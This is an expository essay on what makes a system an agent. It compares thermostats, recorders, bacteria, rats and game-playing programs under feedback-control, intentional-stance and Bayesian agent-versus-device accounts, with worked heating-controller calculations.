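# What makes a system an agent: reactive devices, recorders and the minimal conditions of agency

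## What the question is and which systems test it

Philosophers and computer scientists use the word "agent" to distinguish things that act from things that merely undergo an effect or pass it on. Most people would call a carpenter an agent, but not the shed she builds. Simple systems are harder to classify. A thermostat switches on a heater and a bacterium swims towards sugar, but writers on agency disagree about whether either is an agent and about what it would take to be one.

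A thermometer, a data logger and a thermostat set to 20 °C are in a room that has cooled to 18 °C. The liquid in the thermometer falls to the 18 mark. The logger adds the temperature to a file of some ten thousand earlier readings. The thermostat closes a switch that turns on the heater, and a few minutes later its sensor registers a higher temperature as a result. The thermostat keeps no record, so it holds far less information than the logger, but it is the only one of the three that has changed the room's temperature. One might therefore call it an agent, but one could also hold that a switch closing in the cold is no more an action than a puddle freezing.

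### The parts of the description

A system is whatever part of the world one chooses to study as a unit. Its environment is everything outside it that it affects or that affects it, and the boundary is the line between the two. Where the boundary is drawn changes what the system can do. The logger alone does nothing to the room, but the logger plus a caretaker who reads the file every hour and adjusts the radiator is a working heating control. The caretaker's work doesn't make the logger itself an agent under the definition in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996), because an agent must not need another entity to interpret and use its output.

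A sensor turns something in the environment into a signal inside the system, and an actuator turns a signal inside the system into a change outside it. Sensors leave out most of what is in the environment. In *Intelligent Agents*, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge imagines a world with only two facts in it, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. That world has four possible states, which a thermostat's sensor sorts into two groups, those where the room is warm enough and those where it isn't.

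A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does next from what it has received so far. Internal state is any condition inside the system that can differ between two moments with the same input. It is memory if it carries information about past inputs and can affect later outputs. A recording device, such as the logger, stores traces of events but does not use them to guide any action of its own.

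A system has feedback when its output changes its own later input. Franklin and Graesser's example of a program without feedback is payroll software, which reads in hours worked and prints cheques that normally don't affect what it reads next. Learning is a lasting change in a system's policy caused by its own past inputs and their results.

### Three forms of policy

Write *o* for the present input, *m* for the memory, *a* for the output and π for the policy. In the simplest form the output depends on the present input alone:

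a = π(o)

A system with such a policy is reactive. The standard example is Wooldridge's thermostat, which turns the heater off if the temperature is OK and on otherwise. (Many real thermostats turn the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Between those temperatures their output depends on whether the heater is already running, which requires one bit of memory. Below, "the thermostat" means the simpler device.) Reactive policies can produce livelier behaviour than the formula suggests. An early example in *Stimulus–Response Agents* is Grey Walter's *Machina speculatrix*, a wheeled machine with photocells and two vacuum tubes that drove towards moderate light and steered away from bright light.

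In the next form the output depends on the input and on a stored state, and a second fixed rule updates the state:

a = π(o, m), and then m′ = u(m, o)

The textbook section *Agents and Environments* describes a program that buys a household's toilet paper. It orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it orders one dozen if fewer than a dozen are in stock, and nothing if not. The program could store the last 20 prices, or it could get nearly the same result by keeping a single running estimate that moves a twentieth of the way towards each new price. So a system can act on its history without keeping anything that looks like a record of it.

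Memory of this kind does not change the rule. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the burrow and checks again, and by their account it will repeat this dozens of times. The wasp keeps track of its place in the sequence but does not register that the sequence is failing.

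In the remaining form the rule changes too. After each round, a learning procedure L takes the old policy, what came in, what the system did and what resulted (*r*), and yields a new policy:

a = π(o, m), and then π′ = L(π, o, a, r)

The line between changing the state and changing the rule is less firm than the notation suggests. One can move the adjustable numbers out of π and into *m*, which turns the learner into a fixed rule with a larger memory. *Agents and Environments* does this by counting a running estimate of how good each action is, which many learning programs learn, as one possible content of memory. Wooldridge shows that any system with internal state behaves exactly like some fixed function from whole histories of input to actions. Reactive systems still differ in behaviour, since most functions of history have no reactive equivalent. But behaviour alone will not always distinguish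 a system that has learned from one that remembers a great deal, so an account that bases agency on learning must also specify which changes count as lasting changes of policy.

### The test cases

Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions of "agent" that researchers and companies were using at the time, and found no agreement. They suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that theirs had too. Using a fixed series of examples gives some protection against this. The ten systems below run from one that nobody regards as an agent to one that almost everybody does, and several adjacent systems differ in roughly one respect.

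| System | Does its stored past guide its output? | Does its output change its later input? | Does its policy change in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Only as leftover heat | No | No |
| Thermometer | No | No | No |
| Data logger or camera | No, though it stores a great deal | No | No |
| Motion-activated light | No | Hardly | No |
| On-off thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Controller with an error accumulator | Yes, through a running total | Yes | No |
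| Thermostat that learns a household's habits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes, over seconds | Yes | Disputed |
| Game-playing program with a frozen policy | No, the position on the board is enough | Yes, through the next position | No, though it did in training |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rock stays warm after sunset and will heat a hand laid on it, so, taken literally, the definition gives it a memory of the afternoon. Any account that uses memory to distinguish agents from other systems will need a stricter criterion than this.

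Unlike the logger, the motion-activated light acts on its surroundings, but its lamp has little effect on the movement its sensor detects, and the device doesn't depend on that effect. The thermostat's output changes the temperature it measures, which in turn determines its next output. The thermostat also has a setpoint, but that comes from someone else. *Agents Situated in Environments* notes that the preferences embedded in an agent are often its designer's.

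The error accumulator adds memory to the thermostat. Suppose a draught holds the room at 19 °C when the setpoint is 20 °C. A controller that sets the heater's power in proportion to the present gap measures a gap of one degree at every reading, supplies the same power each time, and leaves the room at 19 °C. A controller that also adds up the gaps reaches a total of one, then two, then three, and raises the power with the total until the gap closes. Its output depends on all its past readings, but the rule it applies to them stays fixed. The learning thermostat changes its rule, so after a few weeks of someone turning up the dial at half past six, it starts heating before then.

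The last three cases separate features that the heating devices don't let us distinguish. The bacterium is a single cell that senses chemicals and swims, and unlike any thermostat, it must keep rebuilding itself to survive. The game-playing program takes a position and returns a move. It may have learned its policy from millions of games, but now that training has ended, playing no longer changes that policy. The rat learns while it acts, and it feeds itself.

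### From rusting iron to acting for a reason

Ordinary usage will not settle which of the ten are agents. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their Actions*, observe that everyday talk of agency extends to plants and inanimate things, as when we say that oxygen rusts iron or call a substance a cleaning agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the earliest English use of the word to an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it means a force capable of acting on matter. Textbooks of artificial intelligence use the word almost as broadly. *Agents and Environments* lists a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its agents. Russell and Norvig grant that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", and object only that doing so would not help anyone understand calculators. They use "agent" as a tool for analyzing systems, not as a way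 to sort everything into agents and non-agents.

The standard view in philosophy is at the other extreme. It goes back to work by Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, both explain action in terms of intentional action and hold that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Anscombe tied intentional action to a special sense of the question "Why?" that asks for the agent's reason. Davidson added that the reason, a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it, must also cause the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. On Davidson's view, only the desire for a haircut explains the trip, because only that desire caused it.

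An action need not be intentional under every description. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes a naval officer who presses a button to summon a steward with tea, but instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, since he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent. A thermostat closing its switch seems like the officer thrown by the wave, because what it does is not intentional under any description. Davidson's condition also excludes the rat, since he held that beliefs and desires require language. Other philosophers credit animals with mental states where these best explain what the animals do, which would make the rat an agent and leave the other nine cases excluded or in doubt.

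Davidson was dissatisfied with explaining agency by intention, which he called an attempt "to analyse the obscure by appeal to the more obscure". He looked for a mark of agency in causation instead, but gave up the search. One of his own examples shows how hard it is to specify the right kind of causation. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip fails. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. A common repair is to require that the movement stay sensitive to conditions as it unfolds. The climber's movement fails this requirement because his hands would have slipped in the same way had the rope been stickier. A thermostat meets a crude version of this feedback condition, since it heats for longer when someone opens a window.

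Many writers want a weaker account of agency than the standard view, mostly because of simple organisms. Ants building a nest act in a sense in which fire burning a log does not, but crediting the ants with practical reasoning to account for this seems excessive. One can treat this as an objection to the standard view, or keep that view as an account of intentional agency and look for a more basic kind. The second option seems better here because it preserves the standard view's account of Larry's haircut.

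This basic kind of agency, often called minimal agency, does not require consciousness. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) treats consciousness as the condition for a much stronger notion of agency. Minimal agency does not imply moral responsibility either: a spider may be the agent of a fly's death, but nobody blames the spider. Nor does it require intelligence. Wooldridge accepts thermostats as agents but reserves "intelligent" for systems that flexibly combine responding to events, pursuing goals and dealing with other agents.

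Six accounts set different minimal conditions for agency. On the feedback account, an agent is a system that senses how far things are from some goal and acts to close the gap. On the explanatory account, a system is an agent when the best way to explain or predict it is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. On the adaptation account, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. On the learning account, an agent's own past, and not just its designer or ancestry, must have shaped what it does. Barzegar and colleagues require modelling, which means that an agent organises what it takes in and uses the result in its later dealings with the environment, so storing information is not enough. The self-maintenance account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia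 of Philosophy takes from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), limits agency to systems that regulate their exchanges with the environment to keep themselves in existence. Bacteria meet this condition, but thermostats do not.

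## Agency as feedback control towards a goal

Suppose two identical rooms have identical heaters. One heater runs at a fixed rate that someone chose for an ordinary winter day, and the other is controlled by a thermostat set to 20 °C. On an ordinary winter day, the two rooms may be equally warm. If the weather gets colder or someone leaves a window open, the first room goes cold, while the second room's heater supplies more heat and keeps it near 20 °C.

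The case for calling the thermostat an agent rests on that difference. It detects departures from a set temperature and acts to correct them, so explaining why the room is at 20 °C rather than 12 °C requires mentioning its setting. The same kind of feedback keeps a human body near 37 °C and a careful driver in the middle of a lane. Anyone who says that the driver acts and the thermostat doesn't must name something else that the driver has. Candidates include foresight, learning and a stake in the outcome, but a defender of the feedback account can reply that the thermostat is a simple agent and that these features make an agent more sophisticated.

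The account also excludes the thermometer and the data logger because, without feedback, neither can bring the room to a particular temperature or keep it there. Storing more readings does not move the logger any closer to being an agent.

### Purpose as control by error

The classic statement of the view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. It grew out of war work in which, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

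Rosenblueth and colleagues describe objects only by their inputs and outputs. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if it depends on error, the difference between the object's present state and that final condition. Such behaviour uses negative feedback, in which the returning signal opposes departures from the goal. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to what is already happening, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

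Not every machine has a purpose in this sense. A clock's designer had one, but the clock does not move toward any final condition. A marksman can use a gun to pursue a goal, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have a purpose, because it changes course when the ship turns.

Some purposeful behaviour runs without correction. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is too fast for nerve signals to adjust it on the way. Other purposeful behaviour combines feedback with prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source that attracts it. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not make prediction a condition of purpose, and their classification does not include learning.

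Their paper never mentions thermostats, but the definition fits them with one qualification. A thermostat on the wall only works a switch, while the heater supplies the energy, so the purposeful object is strictly the thermostat and the heater together.

### A worked example

Let T be the temperature of a room, O the temperature outside, and u the heating, in degrees per hour. The room follows

dT/dt = −0.1(T − O) + u

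The first term is the heat loss through the walls, which grows with the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. The setpoint is 20 °C and the outside temperature is 10 °C. At 20 °C the room loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree per hour, so a heater fixed at u = 1 holds it there. If the outside temperature falls to 0 °C, the room cools to 10 °C with the heater still at u = 1.

Now replace the fixed heater with a proportional controller, which heats in proportion to the present error:

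u = 0.4(20 − T)

When it is 10 °C outside, the room's temperature settles where heating equals heat loss, 0.4(20 − T) = 0.1(T − 10), which gives T = 18 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the temperature settles at 16 °C.

Feedback does worse than the fixed heater on the mild day. The proportional controller produces heat only when there is some error, so it cannot hold the room at 20 °C. Feedback helps when the weather changes, because a ten-degree drop outside lowers the room temperature by only two degrees.

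A stronger response reduces the remaining error without removing it. With 4 in place of 0.4, the room settles at about 19.8 °C. In real systems, where signals arrive late, a strong response can also cause swings. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots its moving target, turns back too hard, and misses by more each time. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

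The controller with an error accumulator removes the error altogether. Let z be a running total that grows at the rate 20 − T, and let

u = 0.4(20 − T) + 0.05z

The total stops changing only when T = 20, so the room cannot settle at any other temperature. With 10 °C outside, z settles at 20 and supplies the one degree per hour the room needs. When the outside temperature drops to 0 °C, the room cools to about 18.5 °C over roughly four hours. Meanwhile, the error drives z up towards 40, and the room warms back to 20 °C.

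| Heating | Room when it is 10 °C outside | Room when it is 0 °C outside | Fall in room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 20 °C | 10 °C | 10 degrees |
| Proportional to the error | 18 °C | 16 °C | 2 degrees |
| Proportional plus running total | 20 °C | 20 °C | None |

The last column is close to Ross Ashby's view of regulation. Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, thought a good regulator stops disturbances from reaching the variables that matter. By that standard the fixed heater regulates nothing, even though it holds the room at exactly 20 °C on the day it was designed for.

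The third controller needs its memory to hold the room at 20 °C. At that temperature the present error is zero on both days, but the room needs twice as much heat on the colder one, and the only difference in the controller is its running total of past errors. This is the simplest case of what engineers call the internal model principle, by which a controller can fully cancel a disturbance only if it contains something able to reproduce it. The memory is still crude, because an hour at two degrees too cold adds as much to the total as two hours at one degree too cold.

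An on-off thermostat with two thresholds stores only one bit, whether its heater is running. Suppose it switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, with a heater that supplies three degrees per hour and an outside temperature of 10 °C. The room takes about half an hour to warm between the thresholds and about an hour to cool again. At 20 °C, the heater is on if the room is warming and off if it is cooling, so the temperature reading alone doesn't determine the output.

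The stored bit reduces wear on the switch, since a device with one threshold at 20 °C would keep clicking on and off. But that device would still hold the room near 20 °C without memory, as the proportional controller does. If feedback is enough for agency, an agent does not need memory.

### Controlling what is sensed

A controller can work while detecting very little. Cziko's *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception* uses a car's cruise control as an example. A sensor measures the speed, a comparator subtracts it from the speed the driver has set (the reference), and the difference determines how much fuel goes to the engine. The system senses only speed, so it cannot detect a hill, a headwind or a heavy trailer, yet it compensates for all three.

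Cziko concludes that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. Cruise control, for example, keeps a car's speed constant by varying how much fuel the engine burns, so one can predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will use.

The American psychologist William Powers extended this idea to living things in what he called perceptual control theory. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), a collection of papers, includes a two-part general feedback theory of human behaviour. Powers held that organisms vary their behaviour to keep their perceptions at reference values, whereas much of psychology treated behaviour as a response to a stimulus. He also arranged control systems in levels, where higher systems act by setting the reference values of lower ones. For example, a driver who wants to reach work by nine picks a speed to hold, and holding that speed determines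 how much pressure the driver should feel from the pedal.

In Powers's version, the goal is the system's setting, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of signals coming from the goal. Their description fits a torpedo chasing a ship, but not a thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 18 °C, because the room contains no 20 °C air to produce a signal. The thermostat instead compares a temperature reading with its setting.

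Most of the ten test cases get the same verdict under both versions. The three heating controllers, the bacterium and the rat qualify as agents. The thermometer, the logger and the motion-activated light do not; the light's effect, for instance, does not correct what the light does next. The game-playing program is harder to classify. It adjusts to its opponent's moves and ends up in winning positions, so judged by its outward behaviour it is purposeful. But a frozen policy that only maps positions to moves may contain no reference and no comparison, and Powers's version would then exclude it. Whether the rock qualifies depends on how one answers an objection raised in 1950.

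### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor went through the 1943 paper almost line by line in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), and objected that its definition of purpose counts too many things as purposeful. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), one of Taylor's examples was a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day. The clock has reached a final condition with a definite relation in time to another event, so under the definition it seems to have had a purpose. A roulette wheel would also gain a purpose under the definition if someone added a weight to it.

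The clock may meet the loose definition of purpose, but it fails the stricter test of control by error because its distance from midnight never governed its movement. Taylor had a better example in a torpedo that a ship pulls towards itself by a rope. If something pushes this torpedo off course, the rope brings it back. One could answer that the torpedo's behaviour is passive, and so not purposeful, because the ship supplies the energy. But Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this answer in their reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Nahas reports that they now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful as well, and gave a compass and the weighted roulette wheel as examples.

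If a compass needle is purposeful, it is hard to see why a warm rock in a cold field is not. The first term of the heating equation, −0.1(T − O), has the same form as a proportional controller whose setpoint is the temperature outside. An unheated room "corrects" any departure from that temperature, and the rock does the same in the field.

One can still separate the thermostat from the rock by looking at how each works. If someone turns the thermostat's dial from 20 to 17, the room settles at a different temperature, even with the same heater and the same weather. The rock has no part that represents a target separately from the surroundings it is cooling towards, and no small signal that releases energy from another source. This seems the right answer to Taylor, but Rosenblueth and Wiener could not give it, because they insisted that purpose should be recognisable from the act, without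 studying the object's structure. Powers's version allows this answer because it puts the reference inside the system.

The same reply answers another objection that Nahas describes. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, which sent them no signals if it didn't exist. An internal reference can specify something that isn't there, just as a thermostat's setting specifies a temperature the room hasn't reached yet.

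Taylor also argued that even a torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship, not the ship itself. Powers's approach suggests testing what a system controls by disturbing something and seeing whether the system opposes the change. The torpedo corrects its course when the ship turns, but does nothing to compensate for a missing warhead. It therefore controls its direction relative to the ship, and the destruction is the navy's goal. By the same test, a thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor rather than that of the room, because a candle held under the sensor keeps the heater off while the room freezes.

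The 1950 reply also contains a question for Taylor, which Cziko quotes in *The Engineering of Purpose*. If a car follows a man along a road to run him down, what important difference does it make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls? It may make no difference to predicting the next turn of the wheel. But Taylor proposed in a rejoinder that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. On that view, it makes a great deal of difference, and the thermostat has no purposes.

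### One switch and many routes

William James had set a higher standard in 1890, that the end stays fixed while the means change. In a passage that Cziko quotes, he compares Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card is in the way, the filings press against it for ever, whereas Romeo climbs a wall that stands between him and Juliet. James says that a frog under an upturned jar of water likewise stops pushing at the glass and searches until it finds a way round the rim.

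A thermostat can vary how long the heater runs, but it has no other way to warm a room. If the heater breaks, the thermostat just keeps its switch closed. According to Nahas, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, writing in 1917, classed the thermostat among systems that adjust to keep a result constant, and doubted that this was enough for purpose. He thought one can speak of means and ends only where an animal tries things out and keeps an action because it works.

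Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, treats feedback as central to agency but requires more than a feedback loop. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he argues that organisms cannot be prepared in advance for everything they might meet, so some have evolved as feedback control systems. These organisms pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the present situation, and monitor whether their actions work. A thermostat has a goal of sorts and a feedback loop, but it has only one switch and one rule, so it does not decide how to pursue its goal. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), Tomasello also suggests that the animals on the evolutionary line to humans used a series of distinct and increasingly complex architectures for agency, and that designers of artificial intelligence could learn from them.

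Russell and Norvig's textbook orders machine agents from simple to complex. The first type, the simple reflex agent, is a reactive system, such as a car that brakes whenever the brake lights ahead come on. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it cannot currently sense. A goal-based agent works out where its possible actions would lead and picks one that reaches the goal. A utility-based agent can also rank outcomes, which helps when goals conflict or success is uncertain. Any of these can be made into a learning agent by adding one component that judges how well the agent is doing and another that changes its rules accordingly.

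In Russell and Norvig's classification, the memoryless thermostat and the motion-activated light are both simple reflex agents. The thermostat has a goal in Powers's sense, because its rule contains a setpoint, but it isn't goal-based in Russell and Norvig's sense, because it never compares the expected results of opening and closing the switch. Russell and Norvig classify agents by how they select an action, so they give no special place to feedback, and anyone who thinks agency depends on feedback has to argue for that separately.

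### Whose goal is it?

A more common objection to the thermostat example is that the householder chose the goal of 20 °C. The philosopher Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. Nahas agrees and adds that a purpose can be borrowed only from something that has purposes. If a thermostat has its goal only because someone gave it one, then something must have goals in another way, which a theory modelled on thermostats does not explain.

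Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo's purpose intrinsic, meaning only that reaching a target is part of how a torpedo works but not part of how a gun works. This difference is real and doesn't depend on who chose the target. An outside origin isn't enough to disqualify a goal. A rat didn't choose the body temperature it maintains, and a lorry driver whose employer has told her to keep to 80 km/h still controls the speed. Making a goal's origin decisive requires a claim as extreme as Jonas's, that a pilot who merely follows orders acts as a robot does.

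The complaint that a thermostat's goal is not its own is stronger if it concerns what depends on the goal. A thermostat set to 5 °C will hold that temperature as well as any other, even if damp then ruins its circuits. A rat whose body temperature was regulated to 5 °C would soon die, and its temperature control would stop working. Ashby came close to this point in 1952, when he described the organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive. But he also compared its regulation to keeping the dials on a ship within their proper range, and Nahas objects that the ship's existence doesn't depend on this in the way an organism's does. The self-maintenance account differs from the feedback account in requiring that a goal belong to the system in this stronger sense. On the feedback account, the thermostat needs only a setting that governs what it does, and it has one no matter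 who turned the dial.

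## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

The game-playing program was hard to classify on the feedback account because it may contain no goal. Someone playing against the program can ignore that problem and prepare for the moves that would help it win, as she would against a human opponent. On the explanatory account, the program is an agent because this method works.

### Three ways to predict a system

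Dennett set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which examines systems whose behaviour one can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he compared three strategies for prediction.

The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. It should work for everything in principle, but the calculation is often impractical. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, the design stance no longer works and one has to return to the physical stance.

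An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to, and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. In a typical chess position, dozens of moves are legal, but perhaps half a dozen have any merit. The observer can use the intentional stance to identify those few without knowing how the chess program works.

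Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. This seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room, which does exactly what a rational agent would do if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. He answers that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern predicts nothing new, since everyone already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. The same answer applies to the rock and the thermometer. Saying that the thermometer wants to show the right temperature predicts nothing beyond what we can already predict from knowing that its liquid expands when it gets warmer.

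But if agency depends on what helps us predict behaviour, it may depend on our ignorance. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, as engineers can predict a thermostat. On this account, people might not count as believers from the Martians' point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not understand what happened unless they also saw that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman on the telephone repeats that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss for dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people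 and a bottle. A Martian can match this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

We can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards a system, but how well the stance predicts its behaviour is a fact about the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes instead that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett's reply makes the pattern in the behaviour objective, but it doesn't settle how much predictive success a system needs to count as an agent.

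### When a single mechanism is enough

Dennett puts the thermostat at the bottom of the range. One could credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He thinks even this is too generous, because nothing inside the thermostat is specifically about heat. The same control unit, attached to other sensors and actuators, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

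Dennett then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being reorganised, and makes its states more definitely about the temperature of a room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins. The difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous, but it is one of degree.

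In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett accepts that there is something to learn from thermostats, but denies that they have goals. He first compares them with a vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. The machine sells a Coke for a dime. If someone puts in a nickel, it enters a second state in which one more nickel buys the Coke. Block called this state a simple analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett rejects the analogy because a thing that wants something does what it thinks will get it, and the vending machine does nothing to get a nickel. The thermostat at least has the right structure. It "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it warmer, and closes the switch.

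Bennett still rejects the description of the thermostat as trying to keep the room near 68 °F, because a simpler one covers exactly the same behaviour. The switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. When a single goal-based account and a single mechanistic account both explain the behaviour, he holds that we should prefer the mechanistic one, because its principles apply more widely and allow more precision.

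He calls his test the unity condition, which allows us to explain behaviour by goals only if doing so unites a class of behaviour that no single mechanistic generalization covers. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. A rat, by contrast, digs, climbs, swims or keeps still in response to various sights, sounds and smells. These episodes share no stimulus or movement, only the fact that each time the rat had evidence that something it could do would get it food, and did it. Recognizing this pattern also lets us make predictions we otherwise couldn't, such as that an animal will go after its prey somehow.

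Christopher Peacocke objected that on this test a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett accepts this. If it turned out that one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's direction controlled a chameleon's tongue, he expects most thoughtful people to say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when somebody discovered the mechanism. Bennett answers that whether the animal has beliefs depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone has discovered it.

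The thermostat and the motion-activated light fail this test, and the controller with an error accumulator probably fails too, because one short formula describes everything it does. The game-playing program passes, even though one network may compute every move. Bennett defines a mechanistic generalization by inputs of one sensory kind and outputs of one kind of movement, and winning positions don't share a sensory kind, nor do winning moves share a kind of movement.

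In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett recommends the unity condition to Dennett as a way to stop "skidding down to where the thermostats are". Dennett later wrote in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality* that they differed on this point mainly in emphasis, but he thought Bennett had missed a class of intermediate cases. Some gazelles, for example, leap high into the air while a predator is chasing them. The leap shows how fit they are, and lions do better to chase other gazelles. Neither animal needs to understand this, so Dennett says that the gazelle leaps for a reason without having a reason for leaping.

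The distinction is useful for bacteria, but it raises a problem for the explanatory account. If natural selection can supply the reason, successfully explaining an animal's behaviour by reasons doesn't by itself show that the individual animal has reasons.

### Calculating the probability of an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to measure how much better one explanation is than another, which neither philosopher provides. It compares only two stances and leaves out the design stance. A "device" is a system described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" is a system described by the goal it pursues. The same physical object can be described both ways.

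An observer records a sequence of inputs *x* and outputs *y*. The first step is to list possible devices *d*, give each a weight w(d) so that the weights add up to one, and average the probabilities that they assign to the recorded outputs:

M_device(y | x) = Σ w(d) · d(y | x)

The second step does the same for agents. Each possible goal *u* yields a policy π(u), which mostly chooses the best action for that goal:

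M_agent(y | x) = Σ w(u) · π(u)(y | x)

The observer starts with equal probabilities for device and agent. Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on what is in the cell ahead and on its own last move, which makes 24 possible situations. There are more than 100 trillion ways to assign one of the four moves to each situation. The device mixture gives some weight to all of them and adjusts the weights as the record grows. In a new situation, it gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has gone left once in that situation, the probability of left rises to 2/5, and if it has gone left all five times, the probability is 2/3.

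The agent mixture contains only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the method computes the quickest routes from every cell. It models the triangle as usually taking a best move and erring at some unknown rate. If several moves are tied for best, they are equally likely.

Attributing a goal to a system can make its behaviour much shorter to describe. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, each the only best move towards one balloon. If we assume the right goal and average over all error rates, this path has a probability of 1/21. Dividing by four for the choice of balloon gives 1/84. If each move were guessed at random, the probability would be about one in a trillion.

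Probabilities this small are easier to handle as negative log likelihoods. A negative log likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability without its minus sign, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Odds from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
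| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the difference between the two scores converts them into odds. For the direct route the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940. An observer who began with even odds would end up 99.9% sure that the triangle is an agent, while one who began by thinking agents a thousand times rarer than devices would be undecided.

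Random guessing would score 34.7 over 25 steps, which is better than the agent description of running in circles. Over 100 steps it would score 138.6, which is better than either description of the random walk. The random walk is therefore classed as a device only because the device description fits it slightly less badly than the agent description does.

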